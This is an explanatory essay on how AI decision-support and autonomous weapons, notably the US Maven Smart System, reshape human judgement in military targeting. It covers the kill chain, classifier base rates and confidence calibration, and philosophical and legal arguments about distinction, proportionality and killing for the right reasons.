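# Human Judgement and Machine-Speed Decisions to Kill in War

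## What it means for a person to decide on killing in war

Targeting means choosing what to attack in war and matching a weapon or other response to it. People once did nearly all of this by watching, reading reports, arguing over maps and giving orders. Software now does a growing share, much of it built on artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer programs that carry out tasks normally associated with human thought. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks at the United Nations, describes how armed forces are bringing AI into life-and-death decisions about which target to attack, what kind of force to use, and how much weight to give the likely civilian harm.

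During the American war with Iran in 2026, US forces used AI to send more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. The figure comes from a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, which the military news site Task & Purpose confirmed as authentic in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. American commanders have repeatedly said that humans make the final decision on every strike. The value of that assurance depends on how the work is divided between people and machines, and on what the person making the final decision actually does.

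### The kill chain

Soldiers use the term "kill chain" for the sequence from the first sighting of a target to the final check of the damage. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. An invented case shows what happens at each step.

Suppose an army expects rocket fire from a farming district and sends a surveillance drone over it. The video shows a truck under some trees beside a farmhouse, with a long shape beneath a tarpaulin. In the find step, an analyst or image-recognition software trained on pictures of launchers can pick out the truck. A person or software must then fix the target, which means establishing what the truck is and exactly where it is, usually by checking the video against another source such as radar or an intercepted call. If the truck is identified as a rocket launcher,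 the result is a target nomination, a proposal that the army attack it. The truck then drives off, and a camera operator or tracking program has to follow it. If they lose it, they have to return to an earlier step.

In the target step, staff choose a weapon and check the strike against the law, the commander's orders and the rules of engagement, the directives on when troops may use force. Software can match the truck with a suitable missile and estimate the blast. A lawyer and a commander can ask who lives in the farmhouse. In the engage step, a pilot releases the missile, or a weapon with its own recognition software identifies the truck and dives at it. Finally, a person or a program assesses the wreck and recommends whether to strike again.

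The steps can be split between places, so that no one person has to see them all. Penney (2023), in *Winning the Kill Chain Competition*, sketches a chain in which a satellite finds the target, an aircraft fixes and tracks it, a battle manager on the ground assigns a bomber, and another satellite guides the bomb.

The steps also vary in how long they take. In the U.S. Air Force, deliberate targeting puts targets into a plan beforehand, in cycles that commonly run 72 to 96 hours, while dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up too late for the plan and may leave only minutes. The steps are supposed to stay the same in substance. But even without AI, when an armed drone itself detects the target, find and fix can happen almost at once, and the attack can follow without a long round of coordination and approval.

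The early steps in targeting shape much of the outcome. Once an analyst or software has labelled a truck a launcher, everyone later in the process works from that label. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that intelligence analysis and the merging of sensor data often explain why a force hit one target and not another. A person who is involved only at the engage step may therefore be approving or rejecting a target that other people, or a program, have already identified.

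### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and diplomats describe a person's role in an attack by its relation to a control loop. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks on its own while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, no one is involved once the system is running.

The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) treats the difference between being on the loop and out of the loop as one of degree. Its example is a sentry gun that fires at anything moving inside a set area. A commander can switch the gun off, which looks like being on the loop, but the entry counts it as out of the loop because it selects and fires at targets unaided. A supervisor who has half a second to use an off switch is only nominally on the loop.

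The degree of human control can also change while a weapon is in flight. Loitering munitions are drones that circle over an area and then dive on a target, usually with a person's approval. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* cites reports that Ukrainian forces use some that strike without approval in the final stage.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A long-established example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends US Navy ships against incoming missiles. It also shows that a weapon can be autonomous without using AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, points out in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (2019) that existing air-defence weapons with autonomous modes generally run on simple,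 rule-based software. Agreement on the term "autonomous weapon" has been hard to reach, as Tan noted in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026).

A decision-support system gathers data and recommends targets or actions, while a person formally decides. The ICRC's *Algorithms of war* (2023) describes such systems as tools that display, combine or analyse data and sometimes make recommendations or predictions. One example is Lattice, made by the American company Anduril. Davidovic says it merges the feeds of many sensors into a single picture, filters and ranks what the operator sees, and can recommend an action, such as sending a drone for a closer look when the data are poor. A defence analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* said American planners relied heavily on decision-support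 software in the Iran war.

Decision-support software and autonomous weapons differ in who or what starts the attack. The ICRC treats software that initiates an attack directly, instead of advising a person, as in effect an autonomous weapon. Lattice can also pass orders to the drones and weapons connected to it, so whether it merely supports a decision depends on how an armed force sets it up. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, made the same distinction to Task & Purpose, between AI "supporting" the kill chain and AI "controlling" it. The distinction is sensible but hard to see from outside, because a person may sign every order and still add nothing to what the software proposed.

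### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law, the body of rules for the conduct of war, applies to AI as it does to any other means of fighting. Three of its rules govern attacks, and all three apply to the truck by the farmhouse.

Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. An attacker who sees a loaded truck in a farmyard, for example, must judge whether the shape under the tarpaulin is a launcher or irrigation pipe. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. If a family is in the farmhouse, someone must weigh their probable deaths against the value of destroying the launcher, and there is no common unit for comparing the two. Precautions require the attacker to take feasible care to reduce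 the danger to civilians, such as waiting until the truck has left the yard, using a smaller warhead, or giving a warning where the situation allows one.

The law also forbids attacking fighters who are hors de combat (French for "out of the fight") because they have surrendered, are in captivity, or are too badly wounded to fight. If the first missile disables the launcher and a crew member crawls from the cab too badly wounded to fight, that person is no longer a lawful target. The second strike needs a fresh judgement, even though the target file still reads "launcher, crew of three".

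The ICRC argues that these rules bind human beings and require those who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks to make judgements fitted to the situation. It concludes from this that software may inform those judgements, but combatants cannot transfer responsibility for them to software. This leaves open how much of the work software may do before the human judgement becomes a formality.

### Two meanings of "human-centred"

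The ICRC's 2019 paper is subtitled "A human-centred approach", a phrase that much of the later debate has borrowed. In the paper, it means that human agents stay in charge. The ICRC starts from the duties of the people who fight and argues that AI should strengthen human decision-makers, not replace them. Because people and machines work at different speeds, it says, systems may have to inform decisions at "human speed" rather than accelerate them to "machine speed" and past the point where anyone can intervene.

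The same paper also considers the people who may be targeted. It warns of a "personalization of warfare", in which systems combine a person's communications, social media and biometric data to determine whether that person may be attacked. Here, human-centred means treating the people affected by a decision as persons. Opinio Juris' *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Armed Conflict* (2020), a summary of the ICRC's position, calls for a "human-centred, and humanity-centred" approach, which can cover both meanings. British defence policy leans towards the second meaning. *The UK's AI Principles* explains "human centricity" as concern for the effects of AI on everyone, "not just the operator", and expressly includes civilians and adversaries.

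Human control over a decision to kill does not guarantee regard for the people killed. Suppose a commander has two days to decide, the complete file on a farmhouse and full authority over whether to strike it. The commander knows that a family is at home and orders the strike anyway, because no one at headquarters cares whether they die. People control every step of this decision, yet they give the family's lives no weight. Armies carried out massacres in this way long before they had computers.

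Conversely, software can protect people without anyone deciding anything at that moment. For example, a missile's software could steer it into an empty field if its camera picked up a child near the truck in the last two seconds, when no person could react. Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, is a milder, real example. It protects people on the ground, and *Warfare* observes that a human's ability to monitor it and react falls far short of the machine's.

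Whether the missile in that example treats the child as a person is open to dispute. It does if regard for someone lies in the result, but not if it requires another human being to have weighed that life. Schwarz (2020), in *Humanity-Centric AI for Armed Conflict*, takes the second view. Schwarz argues that AI works by sorting life into computable data, whereas moral thinking is slow and often has no clean solution, so even a person formally in control may no longer weigh hard decisions or feel their seriousness. The ICRC is less pessimistic, holding that these systems might help people make better decisions and reduce the risk to civilians. It also holds that human control is necessary but will not be enough by itself.

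### Deciding and approving

The head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has said that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (2026), an opinion article in The Stanford Daily, replies that a person who signs off without time and context is merely ratifying the machine's proposal, not controlling the decision. Both claims can be true of the same strike, since "final decision" may mean the last act in a sequence or the judgement that determined what to shoot.

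Suppose the software nominates the truck to two officers on different shifts. One opens the video, wonders about the irrigation pipe, asks for another pass with the drone, and then orders the strike or refuses it. The other reads a set of coordinates and a confidence figure and presses "approve". Both are in the loop, and the log may record the same keystroke for each. The first officer is actively involved, because this person examines the case, forms a judgement and starts or refuses the attack. The second only confirms what the machine has proposed, which is passive involvement. Someone who supervises an autonomous weapon and fails to stop it is also passively involved, since the attack goes ahead unless the supervisor intervenes.

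This kind of passivity predates AI. The U.S. Air Force warns its planners that people caught up in the daily rhythm of operations can slide into "blind target servicing", striking listed targets without asking what each strike is for.

A human arbiter is a person whose own judgement settles whether force is used, and who could have settled it otherwise. An officer who studies the video carefully but has no authority to refuse is not an arbiter. Neither is an officer with full authority who would have approved an attack on a farmer's truck just as readily if the software had shown it with the same label and score. As a modest minimum, Davidovic similarly proposes that human judgement should be among the first things one would mention when explaining in ordinary language why events went as they did, and that it should form part of their justification.

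### Why want a human at all

Davidovic notes that support for keeping people in the kill chain is wide, even where it is unclear what people are agreeing to. Part of the confusion comes from the different purposes behind that support, of which Davidovic lists four. The first is safety, because a person may catch a machine's mistakes before they kill someone. The second is responsibility, which means that when a death is wrongful, somebody should have made the decision and be able to answer for it. The third is dignity, which means that no one should die through a process in which no other human being considered the killing. The fourth is stable institutions, because the laws of war and the chain of command presuppose that people carry them out, and may not work as intended if software takes over their part.

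The choice among these reasons changes what the human has to do, and when. If the reason is safety, a supervisor with a stop button may be enough, provided that person can recognise a fault in time; if a machine working alone made fewer errors, safety would be a reason to leave the person out. If the reason is responsibility, the human must know the weapon and have power over its use, but could be the commander who launched it an hour earlier. Dignity is harder to satisfy in advance, because someone who signs a general permission in the morning has not considered the particular people who come into view in the afternoon. If the reason is concern for institutions, the office-holders to whom the law gives the duty to judge must do so themselves, so a commander could not leave the proportionality judgement to a program, however good its record.

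## How software turns data into a list of targets

Software now often draws up the list of targets that an officer approves or refuses. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, the US armed forces' main targeting software. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to run AI on drone video that its analysts had no time to watch. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir then built the current platform. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the system has replaced "six, eight, ten" older ones. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October 2026.

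The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that between finding targets and firing at them, soldiers in these exercises practised filtering out the unlawful ones, ranking the rest and assigning each to a firing unit.

### From sensor data to a recommended weapon

For the truck beside the farmhouse, the process begins with raw data such as drone video, satellite pictures, radar returns and intercepted signals. US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

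The next step is detection. Engineers train a computer-vision model on hand-labelled pictures, and the model then searches new images for similar patterns. When it finds one, a yellow box appears on the Maven user's screen. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) produces Maven's computer vision. The task is hard because the objects take up so little of each image. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, the NGA's director at the time, told The Cipher Brief that the object of interest fills about 0.02 per cent of a picture taken from space. By comparison, a traveller's face fills about 80 per cent of the frame at an airport passport camera.

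The first version of Project Maven's software, which the Pentagon sent to Somalia in December 2017, processed each frame of video separately, so the boxes flickered on and off. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter whose book on the project came out in 2026, says in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the analysts soon stopped using it. She also told The Wire China that the military volunteers who did the early labelling were inconsistent and sometimes scrawled expletives on the images. Bad labels do lasting damage because the model learns what a "launcher" is only from the labelled pictures.

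Fusion then puts the video, the radar return and the phone signal from the same spot on one map. Whitworth wants several overlapping sources before accepting an identification as positive.

The model also gives each label a classification score, such as 0.87 for "rocket launcher". The software passes on detections that score above a set threshold and discards the rest. A lower threshold lets through more real launchers, but also more objects mistaken for launchers, such as irrigation pipes.

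In Maven, people are supposed to check the labels. According to Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain*, an essay that draws on product demonstrations and training material, it takes three clicks to turn a point on the map into a formal detection. The target then moves across columns on the screen, like a task on an office planning board.

The last steps are ranking the targets and choosing weapons. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how commanders can call up lists of targets by category, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, in order of strategic importance. For each target, the software proposes aircraft or other weapons and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks an option and can order the strike from the same screen.

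Accounts differ on how much of this the system's language model does. Military Times reports that Anthropic's Claude helped to rank targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes. Artificial Bureaucracy describes the language model as a late addition that summarises documents and answers queries. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson explains that the language model does not do the detecting.

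### What Maven's builders optimised

"Optimising" means something different at each stage. Training a detection model means adjusting its internal numbers until its labels match the human ones as closely as possible. The weapon recommender compares practical quantities such as fuel. The measures for the whole system were speed and volume. Probasco found that General Michael Kurilla, who championed Maven at the 18th Airborne Corps, judged progress by the efficiency of targeting. In the exercises, about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Army leaders then hoped to reach 1,000 decisions in an hour. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) gives Manson's figures for later growth, from around 1,000 targets a day before language models to 5,000 with them.

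This speed could leave people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. The army's goal specified "high-quality" decisions and included decisions to dismiss a target, so it did not simply reward strikes. But a count of decisions per hour gives wrong decisions the same weight as right ones. To include quality in the calculation, someone has to decide how heavily to weigh each kind of mistake.

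### The threshold as a moral choice

Suppose the software could report *p*, the true probability that a target is lawful. A commander could still strike an unlawful target, causing harm C1, or hold fire against a lawful one, allowing harm C2 because the launcher may later be used to kill people.

If the commander strikes, the chance of a wrongful strike is 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C1. If the commander holds fire, the expected cost is *p* × C2. Striking has the lower expected cost when

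(1 − *p*) × C1 < *p* × C2.

Adding *p* × C1 to both sides gives C1 < *p* × (C1 + C2), and so the rule is to strike if

*p* > C1 / (C1 + C2).

If a wrongful strike counts as nine times as bad as a missed target, the threshold is 0.9. If the two count the same, it falls to 0.5. If a wrongful strike counts as 99 times as bad, it rises to 0.99.

Sensor data can improve the estimate of *p* but cannot supply the ratio of C1 to C2. An engineer can measure how often the label "launcher" is correct, whereas deciding how many launchers an army should let go to avoid killing one farmer takes a moral judgement. Someone makes that judgement before the truck comes into view. That person may be a commander who thought hard about it, or a programmer who left the threshold at 0.5 and so treated killing the farmer as no worse than missing a launcher.

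The rule also gives every launcher the same value, even one with no rockets left, and leaves out the option of sending the drone round again. A high *p* also doesn't settle whether a strike is proportionate, since the truck may be a lawful target with a family sleeping a few metres away.

### Why most of the people flagged can be civilians

The rule depends on *p*, which a classifier's error rates do not give directly. For example, a district might have 10,000 people, of whom 1 per cent are fighters, and a classifier might find 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the civilians.

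| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Civilians | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 people flagged, only 90 are fighters, or about 15 per cent, which is far below a threshold of 0.9. The classifier has performed as advertised, but civilians are so numerous that the small share flagged by mistake outnumbers the fighters flagged, even though those are nearly all the fighters there are. Statisticians call the share of fighters in the population, here 1 per cent, the base rate.

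Suppose the same classifier were used in wartime on 10,000 vessels in a stretch of sea, where 90 per cent are hostile because civilian ships have had time to leave. It would flag 8,100 hostile vessels and 50 civilian ones, so more than 99 per cent of its flags would be right. American planners reason in a similar way. Bateman and Manson discuss a possible war over Taiwan in which US forces might rely on weak algorithms inside a cleared sea zone but would want much better ones in a city.

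Fusion can help with a low base rate if the sources make their mistakes independently. Suppose a second such source, with the same error rates as the first, checks the 585 people. It flags 81 of the 90 fighters and about 25 of the 495 civilians, which raises the share of fighters among those flagged to about 77 per cent. A third would raise it to 98 per cent. If the second source makes the same mistakes as the first, the share stays at 15 per cent, even though the file seems to contain more evidence.

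### Proxies and stale records

No sensor can detect that someone is a fighter, so software has to rely on proxies, which are observable behaviours associated with fighters, such as often phoning a known commander, travelling at night or visiting a certain house. A fighter might do all three, but so might the commander's brother. His visits would not corroborate the evidence from his calls, because the family tie explains both. Software that rates people, as Israeli systems in Gaza reportedly have, also needs examples of people labelled as fighters to learn from. If those examples are people whom analysts suspected, the model learns to identify the kind of people analysts suspect, whether or not they are fighters.

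Proxies caused trouble well before modern AI. In the late 1960s the US Air Force scattered about 20,000 acoustic and seismic sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the supply route into South Vietnam, and computers in Thailand turned the signals into coordinates for air strikes. Artificial Bureaucracy reports that the sensors detected vibration but could not distinguish a truck from an ox cart. The North Vietnamese played recordings of engines and drove animals past the sensors. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks. According to the CIA, the claims for a single year exceeded the number of trucks thought to exist in all of North Vietnam.

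Software can also detect a vehicle correctly without identifying the people inside. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) gives the account of a survivor named Barakat, who described the three men inside as farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two of them died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim.

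For fixed sites, the weak point is usually the record. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that US forces mostly use AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while buildings come from lists that people have compiled over decades. An old entry can therefore enter the process without a detection score, and people treat it as fact. An outdated record preceded the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Software could show that a site has changed by comparing old and new satellite images, but someone has to ask for the comparison.

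The same thing happened in 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo. CIA analysts had the street address of a Yugoslav supply directorate but no coordinates, so they worked out a position from three outdated maps. The building they chose was the Chinese embassy, and the strike killed three Chinese journalists. The embassy had recently moved there. The State Department knew about the move, but the military's database of facilities did not include it. Each review relied on the previous one, so all the approvals depended on a single source.

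### How accurate Maven has been

Public figures for Maven's accuracy are scattered and hard to compare. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a rate of about 80 per cent for people, vehicles and buildings a week into the first combat trials. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of the detections in Somalia were wrong, even after operators had begun to find the software useful. These figures could both be true, because "accuracy" could mean either the share of real objects the software detects or the share of its detections that are correct. An algorithm may recognise four out of five trucks and still mistake so many rocks for trucks that most of its detections are wrong.

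Performance fell sharply when the setting changed. Algorithms that had become good enough in the desert scored 30 per cent or lower in the Philippines, Manson told The Wire China. In Ukraine in 2022 they failed to recognise tanks in snow and scored between 10 and 30 per cent until contractors retrained the models on satellite pictures of the Russian column heading for Kyiv. Machine learning finds patterns reliably only in conditions like those of its training, according to the Modern War Institute (2026). Retraining helped. American soldiers later passed as many as 267 possible targets to Ukraine in one day with Maven's assistance, according to Kraus.

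The clearest comparison between Maven and human analysts comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Military Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The comparison needs some care because Manson found that the project had struggled to establish a human baseline. Human analysts also cannot search nearly as large an area as Maven can.

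Those numbers are more than two years old, and image recognition has improved a great deal since. CSIS reports that Maven's overall performance has improved dramatically since the 2023–24 exercises, and the NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes Maven's detection as highly accurate. The agency has also set up a scheme to accredit models for accuracy and reliability, according to MeriTalk. Manson's sources were less satisfied in 2026. By then the algorithms could pick out a Chinese destroyer, but spray on a boat's only camera could still interrupt the tracking.

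### What a confidence score means

An officer cannot tell from an average accuracy figure whether to trust the box around a particular truck. The software also gives each box a score, but 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance of being right only if the scores are calibrated, so that nine in ten of the detections that score 0.9 are correct. Testers check this by collecting many cases with known answers, grouping them by score and counting how often the software was right in each group. Without that check, the score shows only how strongly the image matches patterns from the training data.

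Targeting software can be far less accurate than its confidence scores suggest. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, while its confidence score was 90 per cent. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

A calibrated score can also become unreliable when the system is used somewhere new. If 10 per cent of the people in the imagined district were fighters, the same classifier would flag 900 fighters and 450 civilians, and a flag would be right two times in three. Testers could calibrate the software properly there, but in the next district, with fighters at 1 per cent, the same flag would be right about 15 per cent of the time, and nothing on the screen would show the difference. Correcting the score requires new cases with known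 answers, which are scarce in war, partly because the people who could have explained what was under the tarpaulin may have died in the strike.

Inaccurate scores also undermine the moral choice behind the threshold. Suppose a commander considers a wrongful strike nine times as bad as a missed target, and therefore lets only targets scoring at least 0.9 go forward. If the scores are as inflated as those of the 2021 program, targets will pass with a true probability of only 0.25. By the same reasoning, striking at 0.25 makes sense only if a missed target is at least three times as bad as a wrongful strike.

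## Whether a calculation can take in the particular case

Suppose engineers correct the software's scores so that a target rated 0.9 is a real one nine times in ten, and a commander has thought hard about how many missed launchers to accept to avoid killing one farmer. Some philosophers and soldiers would still object to letting the software decide who dies. They hold that killing requires a judgement about this person in this situation, which no procedure optimised beforehand can supply. Better machines could overcome the part of this objection that concerns what machines can work out, but greater accuracy would not address the part that concerns what killing requires of whoever does it.

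### Moral judgement and written rules

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published a well-known version of the objection in 2015. They wanted an argument that would hold however good the technology became, since a complaint about poor sensors lapses once someone builds better ones. *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), an essay on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, sets out their reasoning in three lines:

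1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to a complete list of principles.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

The first premise assumes that a computer follows step-by-step instructions and so cannot do what its programmer cannot spell out. The three draw on other philosophers for the second premise. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will sometimes strike us as wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further and holds that general principles play no part in moral judgement, because people respond to the details of each case. Many philosophers who do believe in principles accept that applying them takes judgement. A soldier told to "spare the wounded" must still judge whether the man crawling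 from the cab is too badly hurt to fight. A further rule for deciding that would also take judgement to apply, as would any rule added after it.

The first premise is the weaker one. Maven's vision models learned to recognise launchers from labelled pictures, without anyone at the NGA writing down what a launcher looks like. The blog essay suggests that a machine could infer moral principles in the same way, from a large set of sample cases. If so, a machine may be able to learn a skill that nobody can codify.

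However, a model that learns from examples learns to reproduce the verdicts of whoever labelled them, so human judgement still has to come first. When a new kind of case arises, someone can find out whether the model got it right only by judging the case themselves. This is a real worry about unfamiliar cases, but it concerns evidence and training, and Purves, Jenkins and Strawser had hoped to get beyond objections of that kind.

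### Four people in front of a weapon

Suppose a fighter walks out of the farmhouse with both hands raised and a rifle hanging from his shoulder, while someone behind him is still shooting. The law protects a person who clearly shows an intention to surrender and stops fighting. Software can easily detect raised hands, but the decision depends on whether he means to surrender. A soldier nearby can find out by shouting at him to drop the rifle. A missile cannot do this, and neither can the crew of a bomber several kilometres up. Armies accept bombing anyway, so the example is at least as strong an objection to attacking from a distance as it is to using software.

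The wounded crew member from the truck is harder to judge. The law protects him only if his wounds have put him out of the fight and he attempts nothing hostile. If he drags himself towards a radio, he may want to call for a medic or to call in fire. Better cameras, more examples and the ability to wait a minute and see what he does would help software here.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), who commanded a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, describes a child crouched by a roadside who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers read such a scene through context and social cues, whereas a computer compares pixels with patterns it has learned. The difference is partly one of information, since a soldier who has passed the same ditch every afternoon for a month knows that children play there, and software with a month of video could learn it too. The law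 requires an attacker who is in doubt about whether someone is a civilian to treat that person as one. That rule is easy to program into a weapon, but getting it to detect when a classification is doubtful is much harder, especially when its confidence scores are high on unfamiliar scenes.

More data would not help with the last case. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer collected stories of soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and did not fire. In one, George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, saw a half-dressed man run along a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a lawful target, but Orwell did not shoot, because he had come to shoot at fascists and a man holding up his trousers was visibly a fellow creature.

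Orwell had all the facts he needed, and shooting would have broken no rule. A system optimised to hit lawful targets would record the half-dressed soldier he spared as a miss. An engineer could add an exemption for half-dressed soldiers, but the enemy would learn to exploit it, and it would not cover the next man, who might be lighting a cigarette. The exemption would also turn mercy into obedience, because sparing the man was merciful only while Orwell was free to shoot him.

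Armies have mixed feelings about this sort of mercy. The Strategy Bridge's *Moral Philosophy as a Force Protection Measure* warns that soldiers who shut out the enemy's humanity may stop seeing it in civilians as well, but also that those who see little else may find it hard to kill when they have to. Soldiers who are free to hold fire, as Orwell did, are also free to take revenge. A commander could therefore weigh the loss of mercy against the benefits of automation without concluding that it rules automation out.

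### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have a separate argument against using autonomous weapons, which would apply even if such a weapon always reached the same verdict as a wise person.

They begin with just war theory, the tradition about when and how people may fight, which has long required a right intention. They apply this requirement to individual acts of killing as well as to the decision to go to war. A soldier should fire because of facts that justify the killing, such as the threat the enemy poses, and not out of hatred. They hold that acting for a reason requires a certain attitude, such as believing that a fact counts in favour of the act, and that machines have no such attitudes. On their account, a machine can therefore never kill for the right reasons, even when it kills exactly the people a good soldier would have killed.

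The three philosophers try to make this persuasive with two imaginary soldiers. One enlists because he hates the enemy's race, but only ever shoots lawful targets. The other is a sociopath who follows every rule and is indifferent to the deaths. Most people would be uneasy about an army that recruited such men on purpose, and the philosophers think an autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath. They concede that a machine that made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do could be worth using despite the objection.

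Critics have attacked nearly every step of the argument. *Deploying Racist Soldiers* (2018) argues that the three confuse what makes a person good with what makes an act good. The racist is a bad man, but his shot at a lawful target was not necessarily wrong. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) adds that real soldiers sometimes kill for bad reasons, so a weapon that cannot have bad reasons may be preferable to troops who will only probably have good ones. Heller (2023) finds the same flaw across the whole debate, in which opponents of autonomous weapons compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately and thinks rationally. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, calls the argument unsound. Purves and Jenkins, two of its inventors, have since conceded with Skerker, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality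 of Combatants*, that opponents of the weapons have struggled to explain why it should matter much to a combatant whether a person or a machine does the killing.

The blog essay illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical soldier of sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine without moral reasons that does so 5 per cent of the time. Insisting on the soldier would mean accepting 15 more wrongful attacks in every hundred so that the decisions are made for moral reasons. The argument that machines lack such reasons is therefore probably too weak to justify a ban.

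The argument was not made about decision-support systems, but it has an awkward consequence for them. An officer who approves a strike because the screen shows a score of 0.94 has a reason for killing, but that reason concerns the score rather than the person in the truck. If it matters that somebody kills for reasons to do with that person, requiring this officer's approval does not help.

Schwarz is less concerned with reasons than with what deciding is like. The human task, in Schwarz's words, is "to weigh, and feel the weight" of a morally difficult decision. Classification ends once a case is labelled, but a person who decides to kill may still feel doubt and regret afterwards, even when the decision was right. Schwarz thinks that people abandon this task when they hand such problems to software, and distrusts the "moral relief" that software may seem to offer.

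People who expect to live with a death afterwards have a motive to check the target again before they strike. Feeling the weight of the decision does not guarantee making it well, since a commander can agonise for an hour and still hit the wrong house. Whether those who kill also owe that feeling to the dead depends on what one thinks dignity requires.

### Lives and advantage on one scale

Proportionality is difficult even for those who care only about results. Software can estimate a missile's blast and count the people likely to be at home, but someone then has to decide whether their deaths would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Noll (2013) observes in *Analogy at War* that relating the two requires a third thing to which both can be related. Grain and cloth can be compared by price, but dead civilians and destroyed launchers have no such common measure. Philosophers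 call such values incommensurable.

People can compare civilian harm with military advantage at the extremes. Nearly everyone would call it excessive to kill fifty villagers to destroy one empty truck, and nobody would spare a loaded launcher to save a window. For the many cases in between, a program needs a fixed rate for weighing one against the other. If it gives the destruction of the launcher 12 points and each expected civilian death 3, it will permit a strike expected to kill up to four civilians. If it counts each death as 6 points, it will permit no more than two. When a strike is expected to kill three people asleep in a farmhouse, the first version fires and the second does not, although both have the same sensor data and correct arithmetic.

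The calculation makes other assumptions besides the exchange rate. Adding up points gives the death of a family's last surviving child the same weight as the death of its first. A fixed value for the launcher leaves out the commander's plan, which may make it vital tonight but irrelevant tomorrow. The program also needs a list of the harms that count. Maathuis (2026), in *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, built two versions of a program with different lists. Both use Q-learning, in which software learns through trial and reward which choice scores best in each situation. Both describe an attack by its deaths, the severity of injuries, the damage to objects and the military advantage, then classify it as proportionate or disproportionate, but only one also counts psychological harm. Maathuis reports that each version classified the scenarios in its own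 set well, but that result cannot show whether psychological harm ought to count.

Armed forces put numbers on proportionality long before they had modern AI. *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, gives the example of the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike normally needs higher-level approval. The value determines who decides, but hurried staff can easily come to read "below the cut-off" as "proportionate". The note warns that the speed and scale of decision-support systems could entrench such habits. Human Rights Watch similarly fears that protection for civilians will gradually weaken as states let probabilities replace legal assessment.

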